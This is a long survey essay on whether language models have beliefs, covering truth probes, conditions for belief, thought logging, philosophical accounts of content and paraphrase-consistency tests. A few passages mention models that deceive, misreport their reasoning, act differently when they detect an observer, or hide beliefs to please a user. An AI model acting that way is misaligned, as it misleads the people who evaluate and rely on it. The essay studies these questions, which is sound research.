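The usual tool is a probe. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes to study networks that recognize images. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, explain how researchers train one to detect truth:

1. Collect statements whose truth is not in dispute, about half of them false, and label them. "Tripoli is a city in Libya" gets a 1 and "Rome is the name of a country" gets a 0.
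2. Run each statement through the language model and record the activations at its last word, usually in a late layer. Information in these models flows only forward, so the activations at earlier words can't reflect the whole sentence.
3. Train the probe to predict the labels from the activations. It never receives the sentences themselves.
4. Test the probe on statements that were not in the training set, preferably about a different subject.

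A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the formula, in which *a* is the list of activations and *w* the list of weights:

score = σ(w · a), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a model had only two activations and the probe's weights were 2 and −1. A statement with activations of 1.5 and 0.5 would total 2.5 and score 0.92, so the probe would classify it as true. A statement with activations of 0.2 and 1.4 would total −1 and score 0.27. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the further a statement lies along it, the higher its score. If true statements lie at one end and false ones at the other, researchers call it a *truth direction*. A simple way to look for one is to subtract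 the average activations of false statements from those of true statements.

### Two early methods

Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks, rather than linear probes, on 6,084 labeled statements about six subjects, including animals, cities and chemical elements. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not score well just by having learned the subject. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method on Meta's LLaMA 30b, and at first it worked. A probe on the model's last layer correctly classified 82.6% of the statements about scientific facts without having trained on any from that subject.

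The original statements contained few negations, so they wrote some, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes' accuracy on negated scientific facts fell to 40.8%, worse than guessing. They then trained new probes on all the original statements, including the facts whose negations were used in the test, and on 550 negated statements about companies. This raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%, depending on the layer.

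A probe that tracked truth should have stayed near 83%. One that ignored the word "not" should have fallen to about 17%, since it would have been wrong wherever it had been right before. The result was between the two, so the probe was probably using a mixture of features that correlated with truth in the original statements.

Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels. Their method, *Contrast-Consistent Search*, uses pairs of statements such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". If a model represents one as true, it should represent the other as false, so the probe learns to give the two statements scores that add up to 1. Writing p⁺ and p⁻ for the two scores, training minimizes this quantity, averaged over the pairs:

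(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes scores that don't add up to 1. Without the second term, a probe could succeed by giving every statement a score of 0.5. But the second term also makes the scores useless as degrees of belief, because it pushes the probe towards extreme scores during training, however unsure the language model is. Scores of 0.6 and 0.4 incur a penalty of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 incur almost none.

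Burns and colleagues reported accuracy above 80% on many datasets. When Levinstein and Herrmann applied the method to simple sentences and their negations in LLaMA 30b, accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%, and 50% is the lowest score the method allows. The probes had still minimized the penalty almost perfectly, because they had learned to detect "not". In the last layer, they gave sentences without a negation an average score of 0.97 and sentences with one 0.04. This happened even though Levinstein and Herrmann used the step that Burns and colleagues had included to remove information about negation from the activations.

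### Features that accompany truth

More training on negations might fix this particular failure. Levinstein and Herrmann think the underlying problem would remain, because labels can distinguish truth from another feature only if some statements in the data have one without the other. Researchers have to train on statements they can label with confidence, and the true ones also tend to be easy to verify online, accepted by scientists and common in textbooks. A probe that detected "true and easy to verify online" would do as well on them as a probe that detected truth. The two probes would differ on whether a higher minimum wage increases unemployment. Nobody can supply labels for questions of this kind, which are the ones where researchers would most like to know what a model believes.

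The problem remains even without labels. Requiring scores to add up to 1 does not distinguish whether a statement is true from whether it is both true and commonly believed, because the probability that it is both and the probability that it is not both also add up to 1.

The feature might be simpler still. *How well do truth probes generalise* discusses the possibility that middling models represent "close association", as between "Beijing" and "China". This would be enough to separate true from false statements about which city is in which country. It would fail on "Beijing is not in China", which is false even though the two words are just as closely associated.

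Researchers can sometimes test a rival explanation directly. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) studied models given long sequences generated by a process with hidden states. An ideal observer would track the probability of each hidden state, but a model might track only which token was likely to come next. The researchers therefore measured how much better a probe could recover the hidden-state probabilities from the activations than from the next-token predictions. For one process, the two sets of probabilities are linearly equivalent, so no linear probe could distinguish them, and the activations showed no advantage, as expected. This check requires a mathematical description of the rival explanation, which nobody has for "true and commonly believed".

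Even a probe that tracked truth might not be detecting a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts stock prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and then predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but the uncle doesn't believe them and invests according to what he does believe. Training rewards a probe for being right, so the probe may likewise extract truths from information that the model never uses to tell true from false.

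### Four conditions

Herrmann and Levinstein responded to these failures by proposing four conditions on an internal state: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each condition is a matter of degree, and the better a state meets them, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief.

*Accuracy* means that the state is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs. Beliefs are supposed to help explain why language models perform so well, and false ones would rarely do that. Researchers can test accuracy by applying the probe to settled facts, just as someone learning an unknown language starts with what its speakers say about obvious things, such as rain. A state that registered only whether a sentence mentioned a city would fail, because it would respond equally to true and false sentences about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs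 instead of true ones, since a model trained on lies might reasonably believe them. They chose truth because it is easier to check and better explains success.

*Coherence* means that the beliefs a probe reads off follow the rules of logic and probability, and do not change when only the wording does. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same score. The probe should also work on compound sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's degrees of belief that it is even and that it is odd should add up to 1. The states that Azaria and Mitchell's probes picked out fail this condition, because adding "not" to sentences disrupted the scores. Coherence concerns what sentences mean,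 but researchers train probes on the sentences themselves, so wording can affect the results. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest studying how a model itself represents possibilities, which might get closer to propositions than scoring individual sentences does.

*Uniformity* means that the same way of reading the model's internal state works for every subject. Researchers can test this by training a probe on statements about cities and applying it to statements about plants. If true statements about cities lay at one end of a direction and true statements about plants lay at the other, the model would distinguish truth from falsehood in both subjects, but the probe would misclassify every statement about plants. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this condition is partly for the researchers' benefit. A model that tracked truth by different means in different subjects might have beliefs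 in some sense, but researchers would have no way to read them in a new subject.

*Use* means that the model relies on the state to determine its output, as a person relies on a belief. Researchers can test this by altering the state. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, then shifting its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model switches from the umbrella to the newspaper, it was probably using that state.

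*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a clear case in which a model did not use what a probe detected, which the probe's accuracy alone would not have revealed. The probe was for reasoning, not truth. When the researchers disabled the parts of the network that contributed only to the probe's score, none of the model's outputs changed. When they disabled the parts that contributed only to the output, 92% of the outputs changed and the probe's score barely changed.

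Evidence that a model uses the beliefs a probe can read is often less clear. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) studies models trained to update their beliefs on evidence as probability theory requires. Models chose better when a probe could better read the right choice from them, but not when it could better read the right belief. The researchers conclude only that their probes can't show whether the belief affects the model's predictions.

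Whether a model uses a belief is also hard to test, because a deceptive model needs true beliefs as much as an honest one does but will act on them differently. A researcher therefore needs some idea of the model's goals to predict how altering a belief will affect its behavior.

### Whether models meet the conditions

The early failures led to better experiments. Marks and Tegmark (2023) used carefully constructed sets of simple true and false statements and found that the model's activations for the two separated clearly along a line. Probes trained on one set of statements worked on others, and shifting the activations along that line changed whether the model classified a statement as true or false. But the direction sometimes differed between closely related kinds of statement, such as affirmative and negated sentences about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein count this as weak evidence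 against uniformity.

Friedman and Duede (2026) report in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that later work by Bürger and colleagues found two directions rather than one. One is a general direction, with true statements towards the same end whether or not they contain a negation. The other is sensitive to negation. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences could easily pick up a mixture of the two, and on negated sentences the two parts would push its score opposite ways. This may explain accuracy as low as 41%.

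Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four conditions. They trained linear probes on the *residual stream*, the list of numbers for each token that successive layers revise, and on single *attention heads*, the components that move information between tokens. Large models did well on accuracy. Steering activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior, which is evidence of use. Training on diverse data gave truth directions that held across subjects, so the models also met the uniformity condition. Coherence was only moderate. The results were most encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the results fit some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, which holds that having a belief means having a state with the right role.

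Mendozza and Søgaard measured coherence by using calibrated probes, whose scores should match how often the statements are true, and by applying probes to datasets they weren't trained on. Coherence is a more demanding test than accuracy. Suppose a probe gives "Paris is in France" 0.9 and "Paris is not in France" 0.4. Both scores are on the correct side of 0.5, so its accuracy is perfect, but they add up to 1.3 instead of 1. A model can therefore separate true statements from false ones very well and still be only moderately coherent.

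The shortfall could come from the model or from the probe. The model's degrees of belief may not fit together, as people's often don't. Or they may fit together, but a linear probe also picks up some effect of the wording. A direction sensitive to negation, like the one Bürger and colleagues describe, would produce incoherent scores in this second way. Researchers could test for this by removing the effect of negation from the probe's scores and measuring coherence again. If coherence improved on sentences they had not used to make the correction, the probe caused at least part of the shortfall.

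### Logging a system's attitudes

Truth probes deal with one attitude and, usually, one statement at a time. Chalmers proposes a larger project, *propositional interpretability*, which would explain what a system does in terms of its attitudes to propositions. Its most ambitious aim is *thought logging*, in which a second system would take a full description of a model's computations and produce a running list of the model's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgment with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move.

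No log could be complete, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, and infinitely many other statements of that kind. Chalmers suggests listing only active attitudes, or only the most significant ones, or letting researchers search for those they care about. He would also like the log to show which attitudes were reasons for others.

Writing such a log requires a way to tell what an internal state represents. Chalmers finds that, on most philosophical theories, what a state represents depends on the information it carries, its effects, or both. Researchers can get evidence about the information by using probes and about the effects by altering the state, as they did with Othello-GPT.

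Chalmers reviews four existing methods and finds that each would supply only part of a log:

- *Editing facts.* Researchers located the part of a model that mattered most for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and changed it to produce "Rome". The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, which looks like a changed belief. But asked to complete "Rome has a tower called", it did not produce "the Eiffel Tower".
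- *Probes.* A standard probe tests for a proposition that a researcher has already thought of, so it can't turn up unexpected ones. Feng and colleagues got around this in part by training one probe for names, another for countries and a third for which name goes with which country. Together these can read off that Greg lives in Italy without a separate probe for that proposition.
- *Sparse autoencoders.* These are networks that re-describe a model's activations using a very large number of units, few of them active at once. One trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million units, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. This could give a log of concepts without anyone specifying them beforehand, but a list of active concepts does not show how they combine into propositions.
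- *Reasoning text.* It already consists of propositions and sometimes includes goals and probabilities. But it often misreports why a model answered as it did, and it leaves a great deal out.

Identifying the attitude may be harder than identifying the content. Chalmers notes that it isn't obvious how to extend probes to goals, since training such a probe would require independent information about the system's goals. Belief may also be hard to identify. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) told models that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is actually red. Capable models answer "blue" about Anna's belief and "red" about the cup. The researchers' summary describes a single internal "slot" for both colors and a separate mechanism that selects the color the question calls for. When they took the slot's contents from a question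 about belief and inserted them into a question about reality, or the reverse, the answer moved 87% to 95% of the way towards the inserted color. A log based on the slot alone therefore could not distinguish the model's own belief that the cup is blue from its record of what Anna believes.

A log would also need an account of how beliefs should change over time. Herrmann and Levinstein give conditions only for a model's beliefs at one moment. They thought it too early to say how stable those beliefs should be within a conversation.

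### The case for starting with behavior

Friedman and Duede argue that internal methods are too fragile to settle whether a model has beliefs, and that researchers should start from behavior. Their main example is the difference between belief and *acceptance*. In the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, to accept something is to treat it as settled when deciding what to do, whether or not one believes it. A builder might think timber prices are unlikely to rise by a tenth but budget as if they will, because running out of money would be a disaster. Acceptances change with what is at stake, while beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts.

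Probe experiments on isolated statements don't vary the stakes, so they can't distinguish belief from acceptance. A state of acceptance could be accurate on settled facts, fairly coherent, and present across many subjects, and it would guide action. If so, Mendozza and Søgaard's results support acceptance as much as belief. Friedman and Duede raise a similar difficulty about fragmented beliefs, which a person relies on in some contexts and not in others. Researchers using a probe trained in one context could mistake a fragmented belief for a stable one, or miss it.

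Their remedy is to observe models under many conditions, varying the training, standing instructions, prompts, available tools, and how much of the earlier conversation the model can see. They compare this to research on weakly electric fish. Biologists had studied how these fish respond to electrical signals applied across the whole body, but they realized that prey produce much narrower signals when they watched the fish hunt. They then applied narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism in the nervous system that they would otherwise have missed.

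The argument about acceptance succeeds against experiments that use only bare statements, but it is weaker against internal methods in general, because a researcher can vary the context while using a probe. Suppose a model plans a budget on the assumption that timber prices will rise, and later, with nothing at stake, estimates how likely the rise is. If the probe's score for "timber prices will rise" is low in both cases, this suggests acceptance rather than belief. If the score is high during the budgeting and low afterwards, the probe may be measuring acceptance itself, or a belief that depends on context. Friedman and Duede rightly say that designing a dataset for such a test would be a research task in itself, but that is a reason to do the research.

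In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) varied the sentences that came before a statement and found that the directions that predict its truth are sensitive to them. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applies truth probes to models playing characters from other eras and reports that the direction separating what people of an era believed from what they thought false is almost unrelated to the truth direction. The researchers warn that their truth probe may still be tracking features that accompany truth, such as how likely or coherent a statement is, and changing the context does not remove this problem.

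Behavioral evidence also has weaknesses. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that models often misreport what they are doing and may behave differently when they detect an observer. More behavioral tests may not expose a model that recognizes tests, but internal evidence might. Biologists needed both kinds of evidence to understand the fish. Watching them hunt showed which signals to apply, but finding the filter took experiments on the nervous system. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods are worth pursuing and deny only that they contribute the most. How much they contribute probably depends on the question.

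*Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares internal and behavioral evidence on the same task. It tests three ways of predicting the final answers of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, before they finish their reasoning text: a probe, a monitor that reads the text so far, and a behavioral method that interrupts the model and makes it answer at once. On general-knowledge questions, the probe and the interruption both predicted the final answer much earlier than the monitor did. Internal and behavioral evidence therefore both indicated that the models often went on writing out their reasoning after they had, in effect, settled on an answer. On harder science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved at about the same rate.

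## When two sentences have the same content

Both probes and behavioral tests rely on paraphrase. Researchers reword a statement or question, intending to keep its content the same, and treat a change in the probe's score or the model's answer as evidence against the model having a belief. This assumes that the two wordings have the same content, and philosophers have disagreed for more than a century about what that requires.

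### Three accounts of content

People's judgments that two speakers have said the same thing are not always reliable. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Structured Propositions*, one person says "I am hungry", another says it later, and a bystander remarks that they said the same thing. But each spoke only about themselves, so they expressed different propositions. The question "Is it 2025?" is likewise about a different day each time it is asked, so a model that changes its answer between December and January may be consistent.

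Crawford (2005), in *Propositions*, surveys three theories of what a proposition is, and each gives a different test for sameness of content.

On the *possible-worlds* account, which Stalnaker and Lewis defended, two sentences have the same content if they are true in exactly the same possible situations. "Anna is taller than Ben" and "Ben is shorter than Anna" therefore have the same content. The account has trouble with sentences that could not have been false. Church (1954), in *Intensional Isomorphism and Identity of Belief*, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which was unproved at the time. A slightly adapted version compares "5 is not less than 3" with "No two positive fifth powers add up to a fifth power". Both are true in every possible situation, so they have the same content on this account. Yet a child can see that 5 is not less than 3, while the claim about fifth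 powers needs a difficult proof.

The *Russellian* account, named after Bertrand Russell, avoids this result by treating a proposition as a structure built from the objects, properties and relations that the sentence is about. The two arithmetical sentences differ in content because only one of them involves addition and powers. But a name contributes only the thing it names. English writers also called the Roman orator Cicero "Tully", so on this account "Cicero admired Tully", "Tully admired Cicero" and "Cicero admired Cicero" all have the same content, as Kripke (1979) points out in *A Puzzle about Belief*.

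On the *Fregean* account, which comes from the German logician Gottlob Frege, the parts of a proposition are ways of thinking about things. In Frege's example, one person thinks of Aristotle as the teacher of Alexander the Great and another thinks of him as the philosopher from Stagira. Both use "Aristotle" to refer to the same man, but a sentence containing the name has a different content for each of them.

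Content may not be definite, though all three accounts treat it as if it were. Smith and colleagues imagine someone who is asked where he left something and says that he left it at home. There may be no fact about whether he believes that he left it on the bed. So if a model answers "at home" to one wording of a question and "I'm not sure" to a more specific one, its answers do not contradict each other.

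### Hesperus and Phosphorus

Hesperus was an ancient name for a bright body in the evening sky, and Phosphorus for one in the morning sky. Astronomers later found that both are the planet Venus. Before then, someone could accept "Hesperus is bright tonight" and reject "Phosphorus is bright tonight" without being irrational. Frege explains this by saying that the two names go with different ways of thinking about Venus, so the two sentences have different contents. On the other two accounts, the contents are the same and the person doesn't know it. Kripke argues that "Hesperus is Phosphorus" could not have been false, even though people had to discover it by observation.

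Philosophers on both sides can therefore agree that a rational believer may answer the two questions differently, and different answers from a model would not by themselves show that it lacks a belief. It matters whether the model knows that the two names refer to the same planet, and a researcher can ask it. If a model says that Hesperus and Phosphorus are both Venus, but still says that only one of them is hotter than Mercury, ignorance that they are the same planet can't explain its answers, as it could for the ancient observer.

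Frege's explanation does not cover every case. Kripke points out that most people who have heard of Cicero could describe him only as "a famous Roman orator", and would describe Tully the same way if they had heard that name. They would think of him in the same way under both names, but could still wonder whether Cicero and Tully were the same man.

### Pierre

Kripke's puzzle is about Pierre, a Frenchman who speaks only French. From what he has heard about London, he sincerely says, "Londres est jolie" ("London is pretty"). He later moves to an ugly part of London and learns English from his neighbors without translating it into French. He then says in English, "London is not pretty." He still stands by the French sentence because he assumes Londres is a different city.

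People ordinarily take it that a normal speaker who sincerely accepts a sentence, on reflection, believes what it says. They also take it that a correct translation of a true sentence is true. Together these principles imply that Pierre believes that London is pretty and believes that it is not. Kripke considers the ways out and finds none of them acceptable:

- *Disregard what Pierre says in French.* Then either he never believed that London is pretty, though he was once just like any other Frenchman who says so, or he gave up the belief when he moved, though he insists that he hasn't changed his mind about anything.
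- *Disregard what he says in English.* Suppose an electric shock wiped out his French and his memories of France. He would then be exactly like his neighbors, who believe that London is not pretty. But destroying memories can't give someone a new belief, so he must have had it already.
- *Accept both.* Then Pierre has contradictory beliefs. But he might be a leading logician, and no amount of logic would reveal the mistake to him. He "lacks information, not logical acumen", as Kripke puts it.

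Ignoring both languages combines the problems of ignoring each. The puzzle also arises without translation. Peter learns that Paderewski was a famous pianist, and later hears of a Polish prime minister called Paderewski. They were the same man, but Peter doubts that politicians are musical, so he concludes that they were two different people. He accepts "Paderewski had musical talent" when people are discussing concerts and rejects it when they are discussing politics. So even a test that repeats a question word for word can get different answers from a rational believer if the context changes which Paderewski he thinks the question is about.

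Lewis (1981), in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, rejects the puzzle's assumption that the words after "believes that" always express the proposition the person believes. He describes a possible world in which the city Pierre heard about was Bristol, which had been beautified and renamed after a Sir Ogdred Londer, while London fell into decay. Pierre could be persuaded that he lived in that world without giving up any of his beliefs. They are all true there, so they are consistent. But London is ugly there, so "London is pretty" does not express what he believes. Lewis does not explain how sentences like "Pierre believes that London is pretty" work, and he admits that he has no full solution.

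Pierre is rational on either philosopher's view, so a model that answers "oui" in French and "no" in English might have a belief too. *A Puzzle about Desire (and Intention etc.)* argues that the puzzle isn't specific to belief. It extends easily to goals, since Pierre might want to move to Londres and to get out of London. Again, though, he is excused because he doesn't know that Londres is London. A model that correctly translates "Londres" as "London" has that information. If its answers still differ, either it didn't use the information when it answered, or its answers don't express a belief about the city.

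### Mates's synonyms

This kind of ignorance is easy to have about names because a person can learn two of them without learning that they name the same thing. Synonyms are different, because Kripke says that someone who accepts "Jones is a doctor" and rejects "Jones is a physician" either does not understand one of the words or should be able to correct himself on reflection. Until he does, we can't straightforwardly say whether he believes that Jones is a doctor.

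Benson Mates found a harder case by putting synonyms inside a sentence about belief. Church's example is about the seventh consulate of the Roman general Marius. Nobody doubts that whoever believes it lasted less than a fortnight believes it lasted less than a fortnight. But some philosophers have doubted that whoever believes it lasted less than a fortnight believes it lasted less than a period of fourteen days. If synonyms always had the same content, nobody could doubt one of these claims without doubting the other.

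Church replies by translating both claims into German, which has no single word for "fortnight". In German they become the same sentence, so "Mates doubts the second claim but not the first" becomes a contradiction. He concludes that Mates's doubt was really about English words, namely whether the sentence with "fourteen days" is true of everyone the sentence with "fortnight" is true of. Kripke suspects that if Mates's argument works, it leads to another paradox rather than a definite conclusion. He also thinks the argument doesn't affect simple sentences, because a reflective speaker who understands both words will still treat "Jones is a doctor" and "Jones is a physician" alike.

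Different answers to simple sentences with synonyms are therefore much better evidence against a belief than different answers about Hesperus and Phosphorus, but they are not conclusive. Kripke requires reflection, so a tester could show the model both of its answers and ask it to reconsider. If it withdraws one, the difference may have been a slip. If it defends both by explaining that a surgeon is a doctor but not a physician, as in traditional British usage, the words weren't synonyms for it. Words for plants and animals also need care. Kripke notes that "furze" and "gorse" name the same shrub and usually count as synonyms, but someone who learned them separately might wonder whether they are two similar plants.

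### What else a rewording changes

A rewording can keep the content and still give a reasonable speaker grounds to reply differently. A question may carry a *presupposition*, an assumption that remains whatever the answer. "Have you stopped trusting Caesar's memoirs?" presupposes that the listener once trusted them. A statement may carry an *implicature*, the philosopher Paul Grice's term for what a speaker suggests without saying. "Some senators trusted Cicero" suggests that not all of them did, though it would still be true if they all did. A model that accepts the sentence with "all" but rejects the one with "some" has made a logical mistake if it was judging literal meaning, but it may have rejected the second sentence only because of the implicature.

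Emphasis and politeness matter too. "Cicero exposed the plot" and "The plot was exposed by Cicero" direct attention to different things, and "Would you mind telling me whether Cicero exposed it?" invites a gentler reply than "Did Cicero expose it?" A question can also show which answer the speaker expects.

The table shows whether five rewordings of the question "Do you believe that Cicero was more honest than Caesar?" ask about a belief with the same content.

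| Rewording | Possible worlds | Russellian | Fregean | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you think that Cicero was more honest than Caesar? | Same | Same | Same | Slightly less formal |
| Do you believe that Tully was more honest than Caesar? | Same | Same | Different, if the listener thinks of Tully in another way | Less familiar name |
| Do you believe that Caesar was less honest than Cicero? | Same | Different, if structure counts strictly | Different, if structure counts strictly | Emphasis on Caesar's failings |
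| Surely you don't believe that Cicero was more honest than Caesar? | Same | Same | Same | Expects "no" |
| Do you realize that Cicero was more honest than Caesar? | Same | Same | Same | Presupposes that he was, and asks about knowledge |

A researcher deciding which of these belong in a test would do better to ask whether someone who understood both questions, and had the information the model has, could reasonably give different answers. The accounts of content do not settle the matter. On a strict Russellian or Fregean view, "Caesar was less honest than Cicero" differs in content from the original because it has a different structure. (A less strict Russellian could say that "more honest than" and "less honest than" pick out the same relation, with its terms in opposite order.) But nobody who understands both sentences could reasonably accept one and reject the other, so different answers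 would still count against the model's having the belief. The two arithmetical sentences have the same content on the possible-worlds account, but a rational person may well answer them differently.

The question beginning "Surely" keeps the content on every account but tempts the listener to agree. If a model says "yes" to the original and "no, I don't" to this one, its stated attitude depends on what the user seems to expect. It may have no belief about Cicero, or it may have one and hide it to be agreeable, as people do. A "yes" to this question could also mean either "Yes, I do believe it" or "Yes, you're right, I don't", and a test that compares only the words will treat these as the same answer. A model asked the "Do you realize" question might say "no" even though it believes that Cicero was more honest, because it doesn't think anyone can know such a thing.

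### Information available for one purpose and not another

So far, believers could be excused for giving different answers when they lacked some information, but people also fail to use information they have. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, recall that computer hackers in the early 1980s prized "reverse phone books", which list the same names and numbers as ordinary phone books but in order of number. Someone who has only a number can find the name quickly in a reverse phone book but not in an ordinary one.

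People can sometimes recall a piece of information when asked one question but not when asked another. In Elga and Rayo's example, Jack has a neighbor called Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says that she is the person in 23-H. When asked who lives in 23-H, he groans and says that he knows this, but he can't produce the name. If we say he believes that the person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden, we should expect him to answer both questions, and if we say he doesn't, we should expect him to answer neither. Elga and Rayo conclude that we have to say which information is available to him under which conditions. They call the conditions *elicitation conditions* and record the information available under each in an *access table*.

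This idea, *fragmentation*, goes back to Lewis and Stalnaker. In a case that Elga and Rayo adapt from Lewis, Andy uses one mental map when he walks to Leicester Square and another when he goes by train. Charing Cross Road runs east to west on the first map and north to south on the second. Stalnaker held that a person believes something if at least one of their separate belief states implies it. Elga and Rayo think this attributes too many beliefs. They would attribute a belief to a fragmented person only if the access table predicts enough of the behavior that people ordinarily associate with that belief.

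A fragmented believer can also be confident on both sides of a question. Elga and Rayo describe a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police lineups but helps a sketch artist draw a fat man with no beard. She never hesitates, so calling her uncertain would be wrong. Calling her beliefs contradictory would be uninformative, because that would also describe a witness who picked beardless men and helped draw bearded ones. An access table, which lists the information available to a person for each task, distinguishes the two witnesses. Similarly, reporting that a model treats a library function as safe when asked about it but avoids it when writing code is more useful than reporting that the model is inconsistent.

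A researcher could use fragmentation to explain away any inconsistency. If a model's answers changed with every comma, the researcher could always add another row to the table. Elga and Rayo anticipate this, and want conditions fine enough to capture the subject's rational behavior but coarse enough to give a reasonably systematic description of it. A table with a row for every comma would only list what the model had already done, and on an interpretationist view the model would have no belief on the matter. Clashing answers can also have explanations other than fragmentation. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* suggests that in weaker models they can sometimes come from one underlying estimate, which the model reports on different numerical scales when the question changes.

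Wolfgang Schwarz objects that fragmentation explains less than its defenders claim. A bad chess player may have both the rules and the position in mind and still choose the worse move, but the fragmentation account implies that one or the other was missing when he chose. And if a mathematical truth holds in every possible world, it is already part of every fragment, so putting fragments together can't make someone aware of it. For mathematics, Stalnaker had to add that the person learns something new, such as that a certain sentence expresses a truth. These objections mainly concern reasoning, and they weaken fragmentation much less as an account of memory failures like Jack's.

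### The reversal curse

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported that language models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" did not learn "B is A", which parallels the case of Jack. In the experiment, as described in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), GPT-4 made up names and descriptions for fictitious celebrities, and the researchers paired them at random so that the facts would not conflict with anything in the models' earlier training. The name always came first for some celebrities, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the description came first for others. When the researchers gave a trained model a description that had always followed the name, it was no more likely to continue with the correct name than with random words.

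"Who is Daphne Barrington?" and "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" ask for different things, so they are not paraphrases and the model was not contradicting itself. But a single belief should be enough to answer both, and the model could use what it had learned in only one direction. An observer could describe this either as a fragmented belief or as a mere association between a name and the words that follow it.

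*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse (2026)* explains why ordinary training has this effect. When a sentence names the director before the film, a model that learns to predict each token from the tokens before it gets practice at producing the film from the director's name, but no direct practice at producing the name from the film.

Later work showed that this is not a fixed limit of language models. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model trained to fill in missing stretches of text, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Meta's Llama scored 0%. A change to the fine-tuning method then raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen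 phrases intact, which greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that changing only the training data worked for ordinary left-to-right models.

A model that can answer questions about a fact in both directions may still not have one unified belief. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared training methods that reduce failures to answer in the reverse direction and found that they worked only when training explicitly required the model to predict the missing name. Probes and measurements of the models' internal states suggested that the models stored the forward and reverse versions of a fact as separate entries.

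How much this matters depends on the theory of belief. Elga and Rayo's access tables don't specify a mechanism, so two entries that together give the right answer under every condition would count as the same information as one. A representationalist would want to know what happens when the fact changes. If researchers changed the forward entry so that the model credited Daphne Barrington with a different film, but it still named her as the director of "A Journey Through Time", it would have two states where a person normally has one belief. Similarly, the edit that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome did not carry over to the reverse question.

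## Testing answers across paraphrases: comparing wordings or contents

Researchers can test whether a model has a stable belief by asking it the same question in several wordings and checking whether the answers agree. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues did this in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), using ParaRel, a collection of 328 fill-in-the-blank sentences that express 38 relations in different ways. "Canberra is the capital of ___" and "The country whose capital is Canberra is ___" would be two ways of expressing one relation. Every model they tested had poor consistency, though consistency varied a lot between relations.

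According to *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023), models tested on ParaRel could choose only from a fixed list of candidate answers for each relation, so researchers could tell whether two answers agreed by checking whether they were identical. Chatbots answer in sentences, and two of their answers can say the same thing in different words, so researchers have to decide whether to compare wording or content.

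### How the test works

A paraphrase test has four steps:

1. Write several rewordings of a question.
2. Check that each one asks the same thing as the original, and discard any that don't.
3. Put each wording to the model in a new conversation and record the answers.
4. Decide which answers agree, and calculate a score.

The second step takes the most care, because a rewording that changes the question deserves a different answer. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini reword questions from four benchmarks. They suggested a change of structure for some rewordings, such as reordering the clauses, and a tone for others, such as formal or inquisitive. They discarded rewordings that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining rewording asked the same thing as the original, with the same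 assumptions and possible answers. They also used a *natural language inference* (NLI) model, which estimates whether one sentence follows from another, to check that the original and the rewording each followed from the other.

Asking about assumptions should catch questions with different presuppositions, such as "Do you realize that Cicero was more honest than Caesar?" Tone is riskier, because a confident or supportive tone can invite agreement, as a question beginning with "Surely" does. Five people checked about 1,250 of the pairs and agreed with the automatic judgments 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

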